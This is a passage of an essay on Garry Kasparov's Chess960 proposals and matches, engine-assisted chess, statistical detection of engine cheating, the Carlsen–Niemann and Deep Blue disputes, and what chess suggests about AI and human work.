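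Kasparov suggested another version to Frederic Friedel, who described it in ChessBase (2026). Organizers would publish ten interesting positions in advance, and the audience would choose one just before each round. Players would divide their preparation among the ten positions, but they wouldn't need to spend the start of the game working out whether a pawn was safe to move.

Friedel put the idea to Fischer without naming its author. Fischer found it quite good and discussed the details for about half an hour. When he learned that it was Kasparov's, he decided there must be a trick, perhaps that Kasparov had already prepared for special positions. He offered no other objection. Whoever chooses the ten positions could indeed start studying them early, but an organizer could draw them by lot.

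### Kasparov's own games in St. Louis

Kasparov tried Chess960 against leading players in St. Louis in September 2018. The players had 30 to 60 minutes to study each position before starting, far less than the year he had asked for. He lost to Veselin Topalov, 10½–9½, but told an interviewer that reshuffling the pieces made a player "an inventor again", according to Peterson (2018), and called the event the beginning of a new era. Kasparov had been retired for thirteen years, so he had an obvious reason to enjoy a game in which no one could rely on up-to-date opening preparation.

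Kasparov did worse in 2019. McGourty (2019), in *Chess 9LX, Day 1*, reports that he spent an hour analysing the first position with the Russian grandmaster Peter Svidler but was losing 5–1 to Fabiano Caruana by the evening, with rapid games counting double. Kasparov completely outplayed Caruana in the second game, but on move 30 he captured a pawn without noticing that Caruana's last move had changed the position, and he lost. He said that almost any other move would have won, and that he couldn't recover in the two blitz games that followed. He lost the match.

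In October 2025, Kasparov played Anand in St. Louis, thirty years after their title match. Colodro (2025) explains in *Clutch Chess* that the organizers drew one position for each day and let a grandmaster help each player prepare briefly. Caruana now helped Kasparov. The players used the same position for all four of the day's games, so they could learn from each game. This brought back a little of the research Kasparov had wanted, though over hours rather than a year.

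Kasparov beat Anand 13–11. The match was less close than that score suggests, because a win counted one point on the first day, two on the second and three on the third. Kasparov won four games, lost two and drew six, which is 7–5 by ordinary scoring. McGourty (2025) reports in *Kasparov Wins Clutch Chess With 2 Games To Spare* that both of Anand's wins came after Kasparov had already secured the match. The Week in Chess found the play unexpectedly poor for two former champions and noted that Anand lost one winning position on time. Kasparov called his abilities "a pale shadow" of what they had been.

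The first game of the last day shows how Chess960 slows down the opening. Anand moved a pawn one square, and Kasparov thought for more than six minutes before copying him, though he had only 25 minutes for the whole game, plus ten seconds a move. When Kasparov beat Anand with a prepared opening in 1995, he used five minutes for 21 moves.

Supporters say that Chess960 also produces fewer draws. In the 2018 St. Louis event, players drew 42 of 100 games, which Peterson compares with a historical rate of about 50 percent in classical chess. But those games were rapid and blitz, and people make more mistakes at those speeds in any kind of chess. At the 2009 World Blitz Championship, played from the traditional position, only 26 percent of games were draws. A fair test would have the same players play both kinds of chess at the same speed.

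### Objections to shuffling the pieces

Topalov thought professionals would adapt to Chess960, but that people who play only at weekends would have "a big problem". Someone who knows the French Defence can follow a grandmaster's game for the first fifteen moves and understand what each side wants, but that knowledge doesn't help when the pieces are shuffled. Rex Sinquefield, the patron of the St. Louis club and a club player, agreed that Chess960 was much harder to watch, but he found it exciting and expected others to come to enjoy it. Kasparov's idea of using one position for a year would help amateurs more than choosing a new one every day, because they would have months to learn it. Peterson thinks a whole year goes against the idea of Chess960 and suggests announcing the position 24 hours ahead, so that fans could try it out too.

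Critics also object that the traditional position is well balanced, while a random one may favour White more. Organizers can deal with this by having two players play each position twice, once with each colour, as Kasparov and Anand did. That works in a match but doubles the number of games in a tournament. Kasparov's shortlist could exclude unequal positions, though he wanted to exclude the ones that looked wrong to him.

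The loss of history is harder to repair. One reader of Friedel's article pointed out that strong players learn from thousands of old games, which share structures because they all began from the same position. He asked how anyone could train without them. But McGourty noticed in 2019 that players often steered toward familiar-looking positions after the opening, where their old knowledge applies. In 2004, Kasparov said that most of the 960 positions were poison to the eyes. But in his December 2025 speech, he called the traditional position "mere number 518 out of 960" and said that the beauty of chess did not depend on where the pieces start.

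FIDE, the international chess federation, held its first official world championship in Chess960 in 2019. Carlsen later helped found a professional tour, which uses the name Freestyle. In August 2026 Friedel wrote that sponsors were lining up to pay for tournaments with large prizes, and even for world championships. In the comments he suggested that, apart from the easy money, strong players liked Chess960 mainly because they could have a good lunch and walk to the playing hall without weeks of preparation. The reader who had asked about training said he knew Chess960 only as a pastime for the last club night before Christmas.

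## Engine help during games, and chess as a test case

In 1998, six years before he proposed changing the starting position every year, Kasparov tried another way to reduce how much players had to memorize. In León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer beside the board that ran an engine and held a database of a few million games. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess. The players could look up known openings instead of remembering them, but he found that a new idea still gave the player who had it an advantage.

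A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With engines, they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had "nullified" his advantage in calculating tactics. This is plausible, since an engine that warns both players of blunders gives more help to the one who blunders more. But ten games are a very small sample. If Kasparov won 45 percent of his games against Topalov without computers, drew 40 percent and lost 15 percent, he would still draw or lose more than a fifth of their six-game matches.

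In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" online team event, meaning that players could use engines. Two American amateurs running three computers won it ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

### What people still add to an engine

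Kasparov long believed that a person with engines beats the best engine alone. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him in April 2017 whether this was still true, he answered that there was "no doubt about it". Cowen was sceptical, according to the transcript of Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (2017). Kasparov replied that it depended on the operator, and that he was not a very good one.

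To improve on an engine's play, a person has to overrule it and be right more often than wrong. That was possible in 2005, when engines calculated better than people but often planned worse. Engines are now so much stronger that a grandmaster who disagrees with one about a move is nearly always mistaken. There are a few exceptions, such as blocked positions where the engine shows a large advantage but neither side can break through. An operator can also choose which lines get more computing time. Correspondence players have days to overrule the engine or direct its analysis, and they still draw almost all their games. Whatever they add rarely wins a game, though the draws don't prove that they add nothing, since both sides get the same help.

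Kasparov also told Cowen that Magnus Carlsen would have a "decent chance", though below 50 percent, of winning at least one game out of ten against a computer if his losses didn't count. Frederic Friedel passed on a much lower estimate in a reply to a reader of *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026). An expert had told him that the world champion could hope for one draw in ten games, even with unlimited time.

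### Hidden help

An engine this strong is also useful for cheating, and a cheat needs only brief help, which doesn't have to include a move. In the second game of his 1997 match with Deep Blue, Kasparov resigned in a position where he could have forced a draw by perpetual check. In a 2024 interview with Doggers, *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue*, he said he would have played the saving queen move against a human, but assumed the computer could not have missed it. A friend who signalled only that he shouldn't resign would have earned him half a point. In his 2019 game with Fabiano Caruana, a warning on move 30 would probably have gained him a full point.

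Small gains like these add up. A player who turns one draw into a win every five games against equal opponents raises his average score from 0.5 to 0.6, which equals a gain of about 70 rating points under the Elo formula.

Online platforms look for cheats by measuring how closely a player's moves match an engine's, as ChessBase (2023) describes. In a simple version of the test, an analyst leaves out the memorized opening, estimates how often an honest player of the same rating would choose the engine's first move, and compares this with what the player did:

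z = (m − np) / √(np(1 − p))

Here n is the number of positions, p is the expected rate of matches, m is the number of matches found, and z is the number of standard deviations by which m exceeds the expected number. Suppose an honest player would match the engine 55 percent of the time. Over eight games with 25 positions each, the analyst expects 110 matches, with a standard deviation of about 7. Someone who copied the engine on every move would have 200 matches, almost 13 standard deviations above expectation, which honest play could not explain.

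Someone who asked the engine for three moves in each game would be much harder to catch. He would have found about 13 of those 24 moves anyway, so the engine would add only 11 matching moves, putting him 1.5 standard deviations above the expected total. About one honest player in sixteen does that well by luck. Better tests also account for how difficult each position was and how much each mistake worsened it, but a cheat who uses little help is hard to catch with those too.

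A lower threshold would catch more cheats but also flag more honest players. Chess.com had nearly 19 million active users in one month during the boom that followed the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, according to *How AI Transformed Chess*. If a test wrongly flagged one in 30,000 honest players, it would flag about 600 honest people on a site that size.

Even a result that luck can't explain may have an innocent cause. In 2023 Kramnik said that his online opponents played with very high accuracy in 27 of 100 games, while Carlsen's did so in only 3 of 100. Kramnik saw no explanation except that people used engines against him and didn't dare to against Carlsen. The gap is too large to be luck, but Carlsen may set his opponents harder problems, and players find good moves more easily in simple positions. Kramnik estimated that about a fifth of the entrants in Chess.com's weekly tournaments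 for titled players cheated at least sometimes, and he wanted the site to disqualify people on less evidence. The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave proposed filming players in events with prize money, which could provide direct evidence of cheating rather than only statistical evidence.

### Carlsen and Niemann

The best-known accusation concerned a game played in person. In September 2022 the American grandmaster Hans Niemann, then nineteen, beat Carlsen in the third round of the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament, and two weeks later he resigned an online game against Niemann on his second move. On 26 September he publicly accused Niemann of cheating more, and more recently, than Niemann had admitted. Niemann acknowledged cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever cheating over the board.

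Kasparov first said that the withdrawal had no precedent in the past fifty years and that chess needed clear statements instead of rumours. He then criticized Carlsen directly in an interview with a Swedish chess academy. He said that leaving was unacceptable even if Carlsen had proof, and that there was "zero evidence" of cheating in that game. Chessdom quotes him as saying that he had been in St. Louis and had spoken to people directly involved. ChessBase (2022) reported that he understood Carlsen's frustration but thought Carlsen was looking for reasons other than his own poor play.

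The chief arbiter had also said there was no indication that anyone had played unfairly. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who tests games for signs of engine use, found that Niemann had played "well, but not too well". Caruana said he was very skeptical of Regan's analysis, although he didn't think Niemann had cheated in the tournament. Regan's finding is what one would expect from an honest player, but a cheat who had help with only a move or two could produce the same result.

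Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura for $100 million. A court dismissed part of the suit, and the parties settled in 2023. As part of the settlement, Carlsen acknowledged Chess.com's statement that there was no determinative evidence of cheating in the St. Louis game. FIDE later fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing from the tournament without a valid reason, a ruling close to Kasparov's judgement.

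### The charge against IBM

Kasparov had been less strict about evidence when he was the one who lost. In the 2005 interview with ChessBase, he called the Deep Blue match "a fake", scientifically speaking, and said that IBM had to prove that nobody had helped the machine. He also said that he could not prove his own charge.

His suspicion centred on the second game. On move 37, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win two or three pawns and made a quiet bishop move that stopped his counterplay. Kasparov thought this was how a strong human would play. When he asked why the machine had not taken the pawns, he was told that taking them was too dangerous. He objected that "too dangerous" was a human evaluation and wanted to see the numbers. He also could not understand how a machine capable of that move could miss the perpetual check eight moves later. Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's main developer,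 blamed a bug. Kasparov complained that the bugs always seemed to favour IBM, but Doggers pointed out to him that this one could have deprived IBM of the win.

There were good reasons to ask more of IBM than of Niemann. IBM was announcing a scientific result, it had organized the match it was competing in, and only it had the machine's records. Niemann had no comparable records to prove his innocence. But besides asking for records, Kasparov alleged that humans had helped the machine, which he couldn't show. By the standard he applied to Carlsen in 2022, that was an accusation without evidence.

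Kasparov withdrew the charge in *Deep Thinking*, writing that after twenty years his answer to whether Deep Blue had cheated had changed from "I don't know" to "no", though he still thought IBM had betrayed fair competition. He told Doggers in 2024 that he had "buried the hatchet" with IBM, but that it had never properly explained move 37. He also brought up a claim by Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster on IBM's team, that a colleague had told him on the morning of the decisive sixth game to study its opening. Doggers replied that two other members of the team said the key move had been in the machine's opening book for weeks, and that Illescas had since deferred to one of them.

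Burke (2026), in *What if Everything Goes Right?*, finds it ironic that Kasparov suspected a computer of getting help from a grandmaster, when today's scandals are about grandmasters getting help from computers. Burke also writes that professional chess is in many ways the art of imitating a machine. That describes opening preparation fairly well but the rest of the game poorly, since players who could imitate an engine for a whole game would have no reason to cheat.

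### Why Kasparov thinks chess matters elsewhere

In a column for Fortune, Kasparov (2017) wrote that the contest between people and intelligent machines was ending in chess in 1997 but only beginning elsewhere. If he is right, people in other fields can learn from what happened to chess players over the next three decades.

The public stayed interested in chess after Deep Blue's victory, although many people had predicted that it wouldn't. Chess.com had more than 100 million registered users by 2023, according to an editorial that Today in the Markets reposted, and 250 million by February 2026, according to *How AI Transformed Chess*. Those totals include everyone who ever opened an account, even people who played once. But the number of games played per month also grew, from 705 million in the busiest month of the *Queen's Gambit* boom to over 850 million in January 2023. A television series,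 a pandemic and cheap smartphones all helped, so the growth can't be attributed to engines, but their superiority clearly didn't drive people away.

A common explanation for why people still watch human chess is that they still hold footraces although cars are faster. Kasparov called this analogy "spurious" in his 2010 essay, because cars don't help anyone run faster, while engines do affect how well people play. He is right about that difference, but it has little to do with whether people will keep watching, since spectators might enjoy human chess just as much if engines had taught players nothing. Kasparov used the comparison himself in 2024, when he told The Jerusalem Post that people would rather watch people play, "just like" the fastest runners in an Olympic race.

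In *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI* (2026), Kasparov calls himself the first knowledge worker to lose his job to a machine in the AI era. In 2024 he said only that AI threatened his job, which is more accurate. After losing to Deep Blue, he remained world champion for three years and the highest-rated player for almost eight. He lost his title to a human and retired by choice. His career shows that a machine can surpass someone at his work without replacing him, which is more encouraging than his account.

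Kasparov told Damir Marusic of the Washington Post in 2026 that the danger comes from people, and that the machine is "an amplifier" of both good and bad. In WIRED's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), he had already compared AI to a mirror that amplifies both. Chess fits this description well, because the same engine can train a child in a country without coaches or help a grandmaster cheat. But an engine only evaluates positions and chooses moves, so chess can't show whether a more general system might cause unintended harm. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a strong chess player, worries about AI going rogue, according to ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026).

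### Work that no rule protects

The main objection to using chess as a test case is that human players have two protections that most workers lack. The rules ban engines during the game, and spectators want to see people compete. A company that needs its accounts checked usually has no reason to exclude a machine that does the job better.

Judit Polgar, the former grandmaster prodigy, and Ernő Rubik, who invented the Rubik's Cube, defend chess and puzzles in *How can humans prosper in the AI era?* (2026). They argue that the experience of thinking, failing and discovering is worth more than efficiency. An amateur plays chess for that experience, which an engine can't have for him, whereas an employer mostly pays for the result.

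Some work in chess lacks these protections. Spectators don't pay to watch trainers search for an opponent's old games or check variations at home, and no rule keeps computers out of that work. Engines and databases took over much of it within a few years, a change Kasparov welcomed for gifted children. Top players still hire human helpers, so some of the work remains. For most occupations, though, the experience of trainers and analysts is probably a better guide than that of champions.

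Kasparov's answer on jobs relies more on the history of technology than on chess. He told Cowen in 2017 that machines have always replaced labour, and that even people whose jobs are at risk depend on new technology for the growth that creates new jobs. He gave drone operators and social media managers as examples of jobs that had not existed ten or fifteen years earlier. He wanted schools to teach children how to learn instead of specific knowledge that would soon be out of date, and he wanted "safety cushions" for older workers who couldn't adapt. He was less sympathetic in remarks quoted by Verdict, saying people needed lofty goals and creative jobs, not "comfort or handouts".

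By 2020 Kasparov expected enormous disruption from AI. Ricker's *Chess champion Garry Kasparov who was replaced by AI* reports his view that 96 percent of American jobs were "zombie jobs", already dead but not yet recognized as such. Three years earlier, Cowen had raised the concern that AI may improve much faster than schools can. Kasparov conceded that many people would have serious problems, but saw no way to stop the technology.

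Kasparov hopes people will work with machines instead of competing against them, and Advanced Chess was his first evidence for this. That evidence has weakened as engines have improved. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published an analysis of 106 experiments in other fields and found a similar pattern. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to gain when the people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so people probably now help in fewer of the tasks tested.

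Kasparov still sees a lasting difference between human and machine intelligence. When Marusic asked whether recent progress had changed his mind, he said the past six months had increasingly confirmed his view, according to Skai.gr's *Ο Γκάρι Κασπάροφ για όσα δεν καταλαβαίνουν οι οραματιστές της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης* (2026), a Greek translation of the interview. In 2017 he had written that no machine could ever find new directions for AI to explore. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. People had posed the question, so the result doesn't refute him, but it extends what machines can do well beyond games with fixed rules.

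In his 2026 essay, he praises self-driving cars for being much safer than cars with human drivers. This benefit is harder to reconcile with his hope for partnership, because the human driver has no part in it and few passengers would pay extra to watch a person drive.
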